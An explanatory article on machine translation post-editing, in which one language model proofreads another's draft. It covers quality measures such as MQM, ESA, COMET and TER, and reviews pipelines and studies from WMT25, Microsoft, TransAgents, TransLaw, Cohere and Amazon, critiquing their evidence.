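# Using one language model to proofread another's translation, and how such pairings are evaluated

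## What does it mean for one model to proofread another's translation?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text in response to an instruction, called the prompt. In a translator-proofreader setup, one model (the translator) writes a draft translation and a second model (the proofreader) corrects it. Researchers call the correcting step automatic post-editing, a term that is older than today's language models and covers any automatic system that corrects a machine translation.

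The second pass is worth running only if the corrected text is better than the draft. Human translators can compare the two, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use a scoring program or a third language model, called the judge, instead.

### Translating, proofreading and judging

The translator receives the source text and returns a draft. The proofreader receives the source text and the draft, sometimes with notes about suspected errors, and returns a corrected translation. The judge receives the source text and one or more translations and returns a score or a preference.

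With a general-purpose language model, the difference between these jobs can be just a few lines of prompt. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) print examples in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers run competitions known as shared tasks. The translator prompt contains the names of the two languages, the source text and an instruction to return only the translation. The proofreader prompt adds the draft and a list of errors, with an instruction to return a post-edited version. The judge prompt contains a source text, a translation and an instruction to return a whole number from 0 to 100, with a short description of what 0, 33, 66 and 100 mean.

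One model can therefore be used in several roles. The WMT25 organisers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as a translator in one of their baseline systems and as a proofreader in another. The UvA-MT team entered one model, built on the smaller Gemma 3 12B, in both the translation and scoring competitions, so it graded its own translations along with everyone else's. Having a model revise its own draft is called self-refinement. If a model judges its own draft, there is a risk of self-preference, a tendency to score its own output, or that of related models, higher than the quality warrants.

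### One Italian sentence

Lavie and colleagues introduce their competition with a three-word source text, "Non parliamo italiano." ("We don't speak Italian."). Italian usually omits the subject pronoun, so here only the verb ending *-iamo* shows that the subject is "we". The draft reads "I don't speak Spanish!", which has the wrong speaker, the wrong language, and an exclamation mark where the source has a full stop.

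Given this draft, a judge returns a score, which is 25% in the example. An error detector returns marked stretches of text, or spans, each with a severity. For the word "Spanish", it could report a major error in characters 14 to 20 of the draft, counting from zero. The proofreader returns a new sentence, "We don't speak Italian."

The three outputs give different information. The 25% shows that the draft is poor, but not that the name of the language is wrong. The mark on "Spanish" shows where the problem is, but not which word belongs there. The correction supplies that word, but not how serious the mistake was. A proofreader can also rewrite something that was already right, which is known as over-editing, so a changed word is not necessarily an error in the draft.

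A proofreader may be given a score and marked errors along with the source and the draft. WMT (2025) includes an English-to-Icelandic example in the call for its correction task. The source is "Come on, Tenuk, you've shapeshifted into a Thraki before!", and the Icelandic draft comes with a score of 41.0, a major error marked over the opening words and a minor error marked over the part about shapeshifting. The proofreader must repair the draft with as few changes as possible.

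### How people and programs score a translation

Some measures compare a translation with a reference translation, a version held to be good. For most of the language pairs in WMT25, professional translators wrote the references without starting from machine output. Quality estimation means scoring a translation from the source text alone. It is the only option where no reference exists, which is usually the case when somebody needs a translation. The judge prompt described above is a form of quality estimation, since it contains no reference.

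| Measure | Who or what does the scoring | Texts required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | Trained annotator | Source, translation | Penalty points for classified errors |
| ESA | Translator or bilingual speaker | Source, translation | Marked errors and a score from 0 to 100 |
| COMET-22 | Neural network | Source, translation, reference | One number |
| COMETKiwi | Neural network | Source, translation | One number |
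| TER | Counting procedure | Two texts in the same language | Share of words changed |

MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) is the most detailed of these. The annotator highlights every error, assigns it to a category such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and rates its severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set the weights now in common use. A minor error (a small imperfection) carries a penalty of 1 point, and a major error (a real mistake of translation or grammar) carries a penalty of 5. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 as the best compromise between ranking translation systems stably and telling them apart. Purely subjective objections carry no penalty.

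There are two exceptions. Minor punctuation errors carry a penalty of only 0.1, because they rarely affect meaning and are easy to fix automatically. (A missing comma that changes the meaning, as when "Let's eat, grandma" becomes "Let's eat grandma", is a major error and carries the full penalty of 5.) A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors carries a penalty of 25. A segment is the unit of text that is translated and scored, anything from one sentence to several paragraphs.

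An annotator who marked "I" and "Spanish" in the Italian draft as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error would give the draft 5 + 5 + 0.1 = 10.1 penalty points. Some publications report this as −10.1, so that higher is better.

The total depends on length as well as quality. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, point out that a segment with two major errors scores −10, while the same segment repeated twice scores −20, although the translation is no worse. Freitag and colleagues reduced this effect by having annotators mark at most the five worst errors in a segment, but then a sixth error doesn't affect the score. A single misunderstanding can also count twice. Kocmi and colleagues give the example "I've entered the burrata dimension", where the German draft used the verb for entering data, which also required the wrong auxiliary, so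 the annotator marked two places.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is their simpler alternative. The annotator marks errors as minor or major, without sorting them into categories, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. Marking the errors first is partly meant to make the score more careful. Missing text can't be marked in the translation, so a special tag records omissions. In one of their examples, a German draft about transplanting vegetables turned chard into lard and collards into ordinary cabbages, and it scored 17. Another draft, which only dropped a speaker label from a transcript, scored 86.

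The ESA score avoids the arithmetic problems of MQM because a person weighs the errors directly. However, nobody can recompute the score from the error marks, and two careful people may choose different numbers. ESA also gives less diagnostic detail, since its error marks don't include a category. But it doesn't require annotators with MQM training, who are expensive and, for some languages, impossible to find.

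Describing what the numbers mean helps keep annotators consistent, but the descriptions vary. In WMT25, 0 meant "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect", so the Italian draft, at 25%, falls between broken and flawed. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) presents a newer version of the protocol, in which annotators see several translations of the same source together and can score only in steps of 5. On that scale, 25 to 40 means that the text needs a major rewrite. The Italian draft needs two new words and a full stop, which may amount to a major rewrite for a sentence this short. In general, though, how serious an error is and how much work it takes to fix are separate, and a quality score measures how serious it is.

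COMET-22 and COMETKiwi replace the annotator with a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Much of the training data consists of direct assessments, in which people scored each translation as a whole without marking errors. COMET-22 converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content, and computes a quality score from these. Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022), in *COMET-22*, gave the name COMET-22 to a combination of several models, but the WMT25 organisers ran a single model under that name, trained on direct assessments.

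A reference helps in judging a translation, but it can also cause errors. Suppose the draft had been "We don't speak Spanish." It differs from the reference, "We don't speak Italian," by only one word, but it gets the main point of the sentence wrong. Rei and colleagues warn that a metric with a reference can rely on overlapping wording and miss a critical error caused by a small change. A milder problem is that a metric can underrate a good translation for differing from the reference, since most sentences have many good translations.

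COMETKiwi scores a draft without the reference. Its network takes the draft and the source joined into one input and returns a score for the sentence (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022, *CometKiwi*). A related version labels each word of the draft OK or BAD. For the Italian example, the sentence version would have to rely entirely on its training to detect that *italiano* does not match "Spanish" and that *-iamo* does not match "I". If it learned little about a language or a subject, the input does not make up for that. In normal use, both metrics also return only a number, so a user who sees a low score cannot tell whether the cause was a wrong fact or an awkward phrase.

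Translation Edit Rate (TER) counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts of words needed to turn one text into another, and divides the count by the length of the text. If punctuation marks count as words, turning "I don't speak Spanish!" into "We don't speak Italian." takes three substitutions: "I" to "We", "Spanish" to "Italian", and the exclamation mark to a full stop. Three edits in five words give a TER of 0.6. The change of punctuation counts as much as the change of language, and replacing "Spanish" with "Portuguese" would also count as one substitution. TER between a draft and its corrected version therefore measures how much the proofreader changed, but not whether the changes improved the translation, which requires another measure.

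### A better text, a skilled proofreader, a reliable judge

With these tools we can ask whether the final text is better than the draft, which is what matters to somebody who just wants a good translation. The obvious approach is to score both versions and subtract the draft's score from the correction's. WMT does this in its correction task and calls the difference ΔCOMET. (Despite the name, Lavie and colleagues computed it with COMETKiwi, which doesn't use a reference.) They also divided the gain by the TER between the two versions to get a gain-to-edit ratio. If the Italian draft scored 0.50 and the correction 0.80 (invented scores), the gain would be 0.30 and the ratio 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5. A proofreader that wrote "We do not speak Italian." would have produced an equally good sentence, but with five edits instead of three, so at the same score its ratio would drop to 0.3.

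The final text alone doesn't show whether the proofreader is skilled, although people often judge it that way. Proofreading involves noticing errors, fixing them and leaving the rest alone. If the draft had already said "We don't speak Italian.", a program that returned every draft unchanged would have done as well as the best editor. With the bad draft, a system could succeed by ignoring it and translating the source again. The result could be perfect, but it would be evidence of skill at translating rather than proofreading. For this reason, the WMT call's planned baselines include a system that changes nothing and one that discards the draft and starts over. A proofreader that can't beat the second may still be useful, but it's hard to argue that reading the draft helped it much.

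The answers to both questions come from a judge's scores, so they depend on whether the judge can be trusted. A judge that missed the ending of *parliamo*, which marks the subject as "we", would give full marks to "I don't speak Italian." If the same model had also done the proofreading, it would probably have left the "I" in place for the same reason, and the scores would show a successful correction even though the sentence was still wrong.

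Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with those of human annotators. WMT (2025) made this a separate task from marking errors and from correcting them, with two levels. The segment level tests whether the judge can identify the better of two translations of the same passage. The system level tests whether it ranks whole translation systems correctly when its scores are averaged over many passages. Random mistakes tend to cancel in an average, so a judge could do well on systems and badly on single passages. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias towards one system's style. Human annotators also disagree with each other. For most language pairs, Lavie and colleagues had two sets of human annotations for each translation, so one set can be treated as a judge's to see how closely it matches the other.

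## How are translator-proofreader pipelines built?

### From trained correctors to prompts

Automatic post-editing began as a machine-learning problem with its own training data. From 2015, WMT ran a shared task in which teams received source sentences, drafts from an unnamed translation system, and human editors' corrections of those drafts. The teams trained a model on these examples to make similar corrections to new drafts. Human corrections are scarce, according to *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, and developers have since turned to corrections written by language models.

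Raunak, Sharaf and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) did not use the special training. In *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing*, they gave GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, a source text, a draft translation and a prompt that described its role as a post-editor.

*Contextual Refinement of Translations* (2024) combined the two approaches. It first fine-tuned language models by continuing their training on translation examples. This raised their score on BLEU, which counts wording shared with a reference translation, but lowered their score on COMET. It then trained the models to correct drafts instead, including drafts of whole documents. Context matters for a word like "it", which can be *er*, *sie* or *es* in German depending on a noun several sentences back. On ContraPro, a test of such pronouns, the trained proofreader was right 88.7% of the time.

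### A single polishing pass

The simplest pipeline has two steps, a draft and a single correction. In the Microsoft experiments, Microsoft Translator produced the draft, and GPT-4 received the source and the draft and returned a new translation. In one variant, GPT-4 first had to list its proposed improvements.

One of the drafts was a German translation of a news story about misaddressed letters from Maine's health department. It contained "Dear Maine" twice in a row and the non-word "ServicesServices". GPT-4 removed both errors and translated the English greeting into German. It also proposed adding a comma after "Cincinnati", where the draft already had one, and put quotation marks around the greeting without listing that change. GPT-4's list of proposed edits is therefore not a reliable record of what it changed, and Raunak and colleagues warn that the model can propose edits that never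 appear in the final text.

In this design, the proofreader can ignore the draft and translate the source again. To see how often this happened, Raunak and colleagues measured the TER between the corrected text and two others: the draft, and a translation GPT-4 had made without seeing any draft. When GPT-4 worked from Chinese to English without first listing improvements, the TER was 34.9% against the draft and 38.1% against its own translation, so the corrected text was only slightly closer to the draft. From English to Chinese, the corrected text was closer to GPT-4's own translation (84.6%) than to the draft (94.5%), although counting words is awkward in Chinese, which has no spaces between them. Asking for a list of improvements first kept GPT-4 closer to the draft, with a TER of 22.0% from Chinese to English.

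A developer can also have the model proofread only drafts that seem to need it. TAUS's *Automatic Post-Editing Explained* describes a process in which a language model rewrites only the segments that score below a threshold. The system keeps the rewrite if it scores higher than the draft. Otherwise, it returns the draft and leaves the segment for a person to review. This saves model calls and blocks some harmful edits, but only those the scoring program can detect.

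### An annotator between translator and proofreader

A longer chain separates finding errors from fixing them. Sin, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Unsolvable*, built one for court judgments in Hong Kong, where Chinese and English are both official languages. The government had all its written statutes in Chinese before the handover in 1997, but most judgments exist only in English. The system divides a judgment into paragraphs and sends each one through three steps:

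1. The translator receives the English paragraph and five nearby paragraphs with their translations, and returns a draft in traditional Chinese.
2. The annotator receives the source and the draft, along with a list of 30 error types that Hong Kong legal translators drew up. It returns the errors, each with a code.
3. The proofreader receives the annotated draft and five records of nearby paragraphs, each with its source, translation and error notes. It returns the final text.

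The nearby paragraphs come from two databases, a translation memory and a proofreading memory. The system selects examples by position in the text, not by similarity in meaning. Neighbouring paragraphs are likely to share names and legal terms, so this should help with consistency. But the final text goes into the proofreading memory, so an error that survives in one paragraph can become an example for the next. Even the human translations in the collection are inconsistent. In one case, the court's translators used two different Chinese words for "judgment", neither the official one.

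Each paragraph goes through the three steps once. Users can then edit the result repeatedly until it meets the required standard, and store their version for later use. They can also choose the models, for example by pairing a draft from NiuTrans, a conventional translation system, with a proofreader from OpenAI. In the published tests, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo performed all three steps, so the tests covered self-refinement with an extra step.

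The annotator and proofreader helped a great deal when the translator had no examples, but added little when it had them. Sin and colleagues tested the system on one judgment of 200 paragraphs. Without examples, the translator alone scored 0.219 on xCOMET-XL, a neural metric related to COMET. Adding an annotator and a proofreader, also without examples, raised the score to 0.847. Giving the translator five examples instead raised it to 0.838, and then adding the annotator and a proofreader with its own examples raised it only to 0.867. On a second neural metric, that last addition lowered the score slightly, from 0.8745 to 0.8732.

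The 0.219 is suspiciously low, because *TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026), a later project from the same group, reported about 0.66 on xCOMET-XL for ChatGPT translating Hong Kong judgments on its own. Something other than ordinary translation errors, such as badly formatted output, may have lowered the earlier score. If so, both the examples and the additional roles helped less than these scores suggest.

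### A simulated publishing house

TransAgents is a much larger system, designed for translating novels. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation*, modelled it on a translation company, with a chief executive, senior and junior editors, a translator, a localisation specialist and a proofreader. GPT-4 Turbo fills all of these roles, using different prompts.

TransAgents has 30 profiles for each job except chief executive, with details including nationality, education and rate per word. The chief executive picks a senior editor from these profiles and is then prompted to reconsider, because it sometimes chose someone who lacked the necessary languages. The profiles seem to affect the result. In comparisons judged by another version of GPT-4, TransAgents beat GPT-4 Turbo working alone 55.9% of the time with detailed profiles and 40.1% of the time without any.

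Before translation starts, the two editors prepare a glossary and a summary of the book. For the glossary, the junior editor proposes as many terms as possible and the senior editor deletes the generic ones. They repeat this until the list stops changing or they have done two rounds. The senior editor also describes the tone, style and intended readers based on a randomly chosen chapter. Every later prompt includes all this material.

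Each chapter passes through translation, localisation (adapting it to the readers' culture) and proofreading. At each stage, a worker produces a text, the junior editor criticises it, and the worker may revise it or leave it alone. The senior editor then decides whether the text is good enough, without seeing the earlier discussion. The limit is again two rounds.

In practice this approval changes very little. In the published algorithm, the senior editor first gives a decision at the end of the second round, the last one allowed, so the stage ends whether or not the editor approves, and nobody acts on the second set of criticisms. Approval could shorten the process only if the limit were higher, and Wu and colleagues found little improvement beyond two rounds. The senior editor's later review of the chapters and the transitions between them can have more effect, because the system repeats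 the translation, localisation and proofreading stages if they fall short.

In one passage from a fantasy novel, the proofreader corrected errors from two earlier stages. The glossary listed the hero as Rhode and a group of soldiers as the Star Moon Mercenary Corps. The translator kept "Rhode" but shortened the group's name to "Star Moon Group", and the localisation specialist then changed "Rhode" to "Rod". The proofreader restored both names to the glossary versions.

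The preparation depends on a long text. When Wu and colleagues tried 200 short examples from WMT, the editors often misjudged the tone and the audience. TransAgents scored 75.5 on COMETKiwi from English to Chinese, lower than GPT-4 Turbo alone, which scored 79.3. From English to German, TransAgents scored 72.4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.5.

### A coordinator with specialist agents

In TransLaw, Xuan and Kit returned to the Hong Kong judgments, using seven agents (model instances with separate prompts and jobs). A coordinator splits the judgment into sentences and records the finished translations. For each sentence, a terminology agent finds the legal terms and looks them up in the Department of Justice's glossaries. The translator then drafts a translation using the sentence, the approved terms and the earlier context.

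Four reviewers then check the draft. One compares its meaning with the source, one checks the legal terms against the glossary, one checks the format of citations, and one reads for judicial style. Their comments go back for another revision. The loop ends when no reviewer has comments or when the sentence reaches a maximum number of rounds. Xuan and Kit report the number of rounds for three models, which needed two or three.

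A quick finish doesn't necessarily mean a good translation, because a reviewer that misses an error returns the same empty list as one with nothing to correct. In the main tests, one model also filled all seven roles. The citation and style reviewers are given only the translation, so they can't detect when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

Xuan and Kit removed one component at a time to see what each contributed. With Qwen-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the complete system scored 81.86 on xCOMET-XL, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Removing the glossary database lowered the score by 4.75 points, to 77.11. Removing a single reviewer lowered it less, by between 0.9 points for style and 3.1 for meaning.

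### Proofreading as training material

Developers can also use a proofreader while training a translation model. Cohere did this in two ways for North Small Translate, which it released in September 2026.

The first was to create pairs of better and worse translations. The model in training wrote a draft, a separate judge marked the errors and a third model fixed them. These last two steps repeated until the judge found no major errors or ten rounds had passed. If the first draft had no errors, Cohere discarded it, since there was nothing to learn from it. Otherwise, the original draft and the final correction became a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Because the worse translation was the model's own, the training targeted mistakes the model actually made.

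The second was to teach the model to proofread. An internal translation system wrote drafts and a stronger language model corrected them. Cohere kept a correction only if a judge scored it above the draft. It then trained the new model on two formats. In blind post-editing, the model received only the source and the draft. In the assisted version, it also received tags around the errors, marking each as minor or major. The model can therefore proofread whether or not another system has already found the errors.

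DPO raised the model's average score across 14 languages from 76.2 to 80.1, again as scored by a language model. Kocmi and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the corrected drafts, but they also used other material in DPO, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. The next training step used a judge's scores as the reward. It made translation worse in some less common languages, which the team blamed on the judge's weakness in those languages. A weak judge could do similar damage when it selects corrections for training.

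North Small Translate can also draft, mark errors and correct them itself when a user requests a translation, which is another case of self-refinement. This raised its score on the WMT26 test set from 83.6 to 84.4, but lowered its score from 89.7 to 87.9 on a separate test of whether it used the terms in a supplied glossary.

### Model calls, cost and delay

The designs differ greatly in how often they call a model. Some of the counts below follow from the published procedures and are approximate.

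| Design | Model calls | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing pass, Raunak and colleagues | 2 per segment | After one correction |
| Hong Kong chain, Sin and colleagues | 3 per paragraph | After one correction |
| TransAgents, Wu and colleagues | About 15 per chapter, plus preparation and final review | After two rounds in each stage, if the chapter then passes the final review |
| TransLaw, Xuan and Kit | About 11 per sentence for two rounds, plus the coordinator | When no reviewer has comments, or at the round limit |
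| North Small Translate in use, Kocmi and colleagues | 1 per text, or 3 with self-correction | After one draft or one correction |

The 15 calls in TransAgents produce two versions, two critiques and one decision in each of the three stages. Wu and colleagues measured the time and money this takes on 240 chapters of web novels, roughly 340,000 English words. GPT-4 Turbo alone took 1.1 hours and cost $42.10, while TransAgents took 13.1 hours and cost $487.30, about twelve times as much of both. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave GPT-4 Turbo an average score of 85.8 and TransAgents 87.7. GPT-4o's own single-pass translations scored 87.1, so the newer model achieved most of the gain without agents, although it was grading its own work.

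The TransLaw figures are harder to believe. Xuan and Kit put the cost of translating an 11,585-word judgment at $0.39 with GPT-4o alone and $0.35 with the full system. Providers normally charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes, and seven agents going over each sentence in several rounds should read and write more than one model does. The paper doesn't explain the saving, so these figures are weak evidence that additional agents are cheap.

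Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of human work. Xuan and Kit estimate $1,390 for a professional translation of the same judgment, and about $463 for a person to edit a machine translation. Even a twelvefold increase in model costs would be worthwhile if it saved an editor a few minutes.

Proofreading also adds delay, because the proofreader can't start until the draft exists. TransLaw's four reviewers could work at the same time, but each new round has to wait for the previous one. The delay matters much more in a live conversation than in translating a novel. Cohere avoids it by using proofreading in training, so the finished model needs only one call for each translation.

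### Products that combine models

Several translation companies sell versions of these pipelines, but they reveal little about which models they pair. Smartling lets customers choose any supported translation engine or language model for the draft. Another language model then checks each piece of text for grammar, fluency, coherence and word choice, and corrects errors, using the customer's glossary and earlier translations. Smartling doesn't name the second model, so customers can't tell from its documentation whether the two come from different companies.

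Crowdin, which makes software for translating apps and websites, offers a pipeline of up to seven steps, only one of which produces translations. The others gather context, set aside ambiguous text or make corrections. One checks the translation against the instructions the translator received. In a trial with 42 short texts, the pipeline translated 22 and left 20 for a person because their meaning was unclear. Customers can choose a different model for each step, but Crowdin doesn't document a standard pairing of two companies' models. According to the product page, *AI Pipeline*, the process is much slower than the company's ordinary AI translation.

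DeepL's *One model to translate, one model to evaluate* describes pairing the company's translation model with a second in-house model that marks errors as critical, major or minor. DeepL chose to leave the final corrections to human reviewers because, it argues, many errors come from missing context. A second model may detect that a sentence is ambiguous, but without that context its correction would be another guess.

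The clearest documented pairing of models from different companies produces research reports, not translations. In March 2026 Microsoft introduced Critique, a feature of its Researcher tool. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) explains that one model searches for information and writes a draft, and a second reviews the draft and returns an improved report. The reviewer is supposed to strengthen the draft without becoming a second author. According to Microsoft's help page, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft, Anthropic's Claude reviews it, and the feature is available only to customers in an early-access programme.

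Microsoft's headline result is a score 13.88% higher than that of a competing Perplexity product on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. This compares two complete products, so it doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect. A comparison with Researcher using a single model is more useful, and gauravanand reports gains over that version of 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The judge was GPT-5.2, from the same company as the model that wrote the drafts.

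## Does it help to diagnose errors before fixing them?

In a single polishing pass, the proofreader chooses what to change. In the two-stage method, an evaluator model first lists the errors in the draft, with the location, type and severity of each, and the proofreader then repairs only those errors. In the Italian example, "I don't speak Spanish!", the proofreader would have to leave the correct words "don't speak" unchanged.

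The list of errors should reduce over-editing, and a developer can read it to see why a word changed. But the proofreader then depends on the evaluator, so an error the evaluator misses stays in the text, and a correct word it flags may become a wrong one. Researchers at Amazon reported large gains from this method in 2026, but their results suggest that most of the improvement came from example translations they gave the evaluator, not from separating diagnosis from correction.

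### Getting a list of errors from a model

*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) presents a prompt for this job that later systems have reused. The prompt tells GPT-4 to act as an annotator, gives it the source and the draft but no reference translation, and lists the permitted MQM error types. Errors can be minor, major or critical, where critical errors prevent the reader from understanding the text. The prompt includes the same three worked examples for every language pair to show the expected format.

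On WMT's 2023 test, the scores calculated from these lists put 96.5% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as human annotators did, but the lists themselves could still have been wrong. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) point out in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that an evaluator can flag a correct word, miss a real error elsewhere in the sentence, and still give the same total penalty as if it had found the real error. This mistake wouldn't affect a ranking of systems, but it would give a proofreader the wrong instructions.

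The choice of error types also matters. An earlier version of the prompt included "locale convention", meant for problems such as date and currency formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of the errors it flagged across 15 languages in this category, and many were not translation errors. For example, it flagged the word "euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about a €16.50 admission fee, perhaps because the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro. When Kocmi and Federmann deleted the category, about half of these errors reappeared under other headings and the rest disappeared.

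*MQM-APE* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tried to filter out false alarms by fixing each reported error and keeping it on the list only if the fix improved the translation. In one example, a Chinese sentence meaning "Mike goes to the bookstore" had been translated as "Jerry went to the bookstore." The evaluator listed "Jerry" and "bookstore" as major mistranslations, "went" as a minor grammar error and "to" as a minor addition. The same model then fixed each error separately and compared each new sentence with the draft. Changing "Jerry" to "Mike" improved the sentence, as did changing "went" to "goes". Changing "bookstore" to "library" or deleting "to" made it worse, so those two errors were dropped and the score rose from −12 to −6.

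In tests with eight open models, Lu and colleagues found that the filter helped only slightly. It raised precision, the share of flagged text that human annotators had also flagged, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points for every model, and the best model reached only 21.4%. A single model does all three steps, so a misreading of the source can survive them. The filter also can't flag errors that the evaluator missed.

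*MAATS* (Wang, Hu and Ali, 2025) uses one evaluator per error type to try to catch more errors. Seven instances of a model each check the draft for one category, such as accuracy, terminology or suitability for the audience. An editor, also a model, combines their reports and deals with critical errors first. MAATS listed 41,547 errors, compared with 9,217 when one model reviewed its own draft in a single step.

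Some of this increase comes from counting the same error more than once. In a sentence about links for booking a fare, three evaluators objected to the same literal Chinese phrase. One called it a mistranslation, one called it awkward, and one called it unnatural for Chinese readers. The objection was fair, since the editor replaced the phrase with the usual expression for booking a flight, but it was counted three times. MAATS also flagged more text that human annotators had left unmarked, mostly as minor errors.

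Three professional translators then ranked translations from English to Chinese. With GPT-4o in every role, MAATS beat the single-step review 62.1% of the time. With Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 48.3% and 49.2%, so a much longer list of errors didn't reliably lead to a better translation. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) describes a trade-off in which narrow lists of error types miss real errors and broad ones produce false alarms. Its proposed system first sets aside segments that seem correct, then chooses a shorter or longer list of error types for each remaining segment.

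### The Amazon experiment

In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) tested the two-stage method on e-commerce text from Amazon's translation memory, its store of past translations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted translations from English into German, French, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese, with 5,000 test segments per language. Claude Opus 4.5 then listed the errors in the drafts. Seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI repaired the same drafts using the same lists, so they can be compared as proofreaders.

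For each segment, the evaluator also received the examples closest in meaning from a collection of 135,000 to 184,000 translated segments, depending on the language. The prompt instructed Opus 4.5 to flag any term that contradicted these examples and to cite the example as evidence. The prompt also restored the locale category that Kocmi and Federmann had removed and added a short definition of each format.

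Both prompts include an "edit contract" that connects the two stages. For every error, the evaluator must suggest an edit that can replace the flagged text. It supplies the missing words for omissions and marks unwanted additions for deletion. The proofreader must correct only the listed errors, preserve everything else exactly, and record which error each change addresses. If the evaluator lists no errors, the proofreader leaves the draft unchanged.

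The contract is only an instruction, and Wang and Wu don't report how often the proofreaders broke it or how much of each draft they changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the contract prevented over-editing. Under the contract, the evaluator also does much of the correcting, because Opus 4.5 writes a replacement for each faulty phrase before the proofreader sees the list. This may be why Gemma 3 4B, the smallest proofreader, got the highest COMET-22 score in Chinese.

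Wang and Wu conclude that separating diagnosis from repair improves the corrections. To test this, they also had Opus 4.5 do both in one step. The table shows the gains in German over the draft's COMET-22 score of 86.39 (on a scale of 0 to 100).

| Instructions for diagnosis | Two stages (Opus 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5) | One stage (Opus 4.5 alone) |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM prompt | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| With detailed error definitions and edit contract | +0.18 | Not reported |
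| With definitions, contract and retrieved examples | +3.54 | +2.99 |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it to the two-stage system raised the gain by 3.36 points, while splitting the job into two stages added at most 0.55. Without retrieval, definitions or the contract, one stage did slightly better than two. The one-stage run that scored +0.12 and the two-stage run that scored +3.54 also differ in whether the evaluator had retrieved examples, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the split, though Wang and Wu cite the comparison as support for it.

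Even the 0.55 does not isolate the effect of separating diagnosis from correction, because Opus 4.5 makes the corrections in the one-stage system and Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes them in the two-stage system. A fairer test would have had Opus 4.5 diagnose the errors in one call and correct them in another.

The translator also never received the retrieved examples in any run, although its prompt has a place for them. In the Hong Kong experiments described earlier, giving the translator examples improved results nearly as much as adding an annotator and a proofreader without examples. If the same is true of product descriptions, Amazon could get much of the gain in the first draft and save two model calls.

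Evidence for diagnosing errors before fixing them is mixed in the other languages. The two-stage results in this table use Sonnet 4.5, the strongest proofreader overall, and all systems use retrieval.

| Language | COMET-22, one stage | COMET-22, two stages | COMETKiwi, one stage | COMETKiwi, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +2.99 | +3.54 | +0.18 | +1.84 |
| Chinese | +0.94 | +3.04 | −2.03 | +1.59 |
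| Spanish | +6.58 | +7.92 | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| French | +3.64 | +3.62 | +0.64 | +0.62 |
| Italian | +3.89 | +3.69 | −1.51 | −1.65 |
| Japanese | +4.40 | +3.79 | −0.83 | −0.99 |

One stage beat all seven two-stage pairings on COMET-22 in French, Italian and Japanese. Wang and Wu call this result an anomaly in French, but the margins were wider in Italian and Japanese. Across the six languages and seven proofreaders, two stages beat one in only 13 of 42 comparisons. The strongest evidence for splitting the work is in Chinese, where six of the seven separate proofreaders did better than Opus 4.5 working alone, so the result doesn't depend on one particularly good proofreader.

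In Italian and Japanese, COMETKiwi fell with every proofreader, while COMET-22 rose. This is likely because the references and the retrieved examples come from the same translation memory. If a proofreader replaces a good word with the one Amazon normally uses, the text moves closer to the reference and COMET-22 tends to rise. COMETKiwi doesn't use a reference, so it doesn't reward that closeness. Amazon may want this kind of change, but it makes the text more consistent with house style, not necessarily more accurate.

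A smaller experiment in French fits this explanation. Wang and Wu kept Sonnet 4.5 as the proofreader and varied the evaluator. The gain in COMET-22 grew from 1.09 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest evaluator, to 3.62 with Opus 4.5. The gain in COMETKiwi was largest with Haiku, at 1.32, and only 0.62 with Opus 4.5.

Human ratings could show which metric to trust. The abstract mentions strong agreement with human annotations and editors' preferences, but the paper contains no data on either. The metrics may also be less reliable on product text than on the material used to develop them. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues warn in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that most metrics have been built around WMT benchmarks and that their performance in other domains is unclear.

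### A second round of repairs

Wang and Wu also passed Sonnet 4.5's German corrections to a second proofreader, which could accept them or edit further. It received the evaluator's original list, not a new diagnosis, and had instructions to fix only what remained unresolved. COMET-22 fell with five of the seven models, stayed the same with Gemma 3 27B and rose by 0.14 points when Sonnet 4.5 checked its own work. (The paper's text counts six falls, but the table has five and a tie.)

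Sonnet 4.5 found remaining errors in 31.8% of the 4,031 segments, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, found them in only 5.1%. Yet GPT OSS 120B caused the largest fall, 1.86 points.

Wang and Wu attribute the drops in score to unnecessary rewording, but this doesn't explain the result for GPT OSS 120B. If the model changed only the 207 segments it flagged, each would have to lose about 36 points on average to produce the overall drop. Rewording a correct sentence rarely lowers its score that much. Some outputs were probably badly broken, or the model also changed segments it had not flagged.

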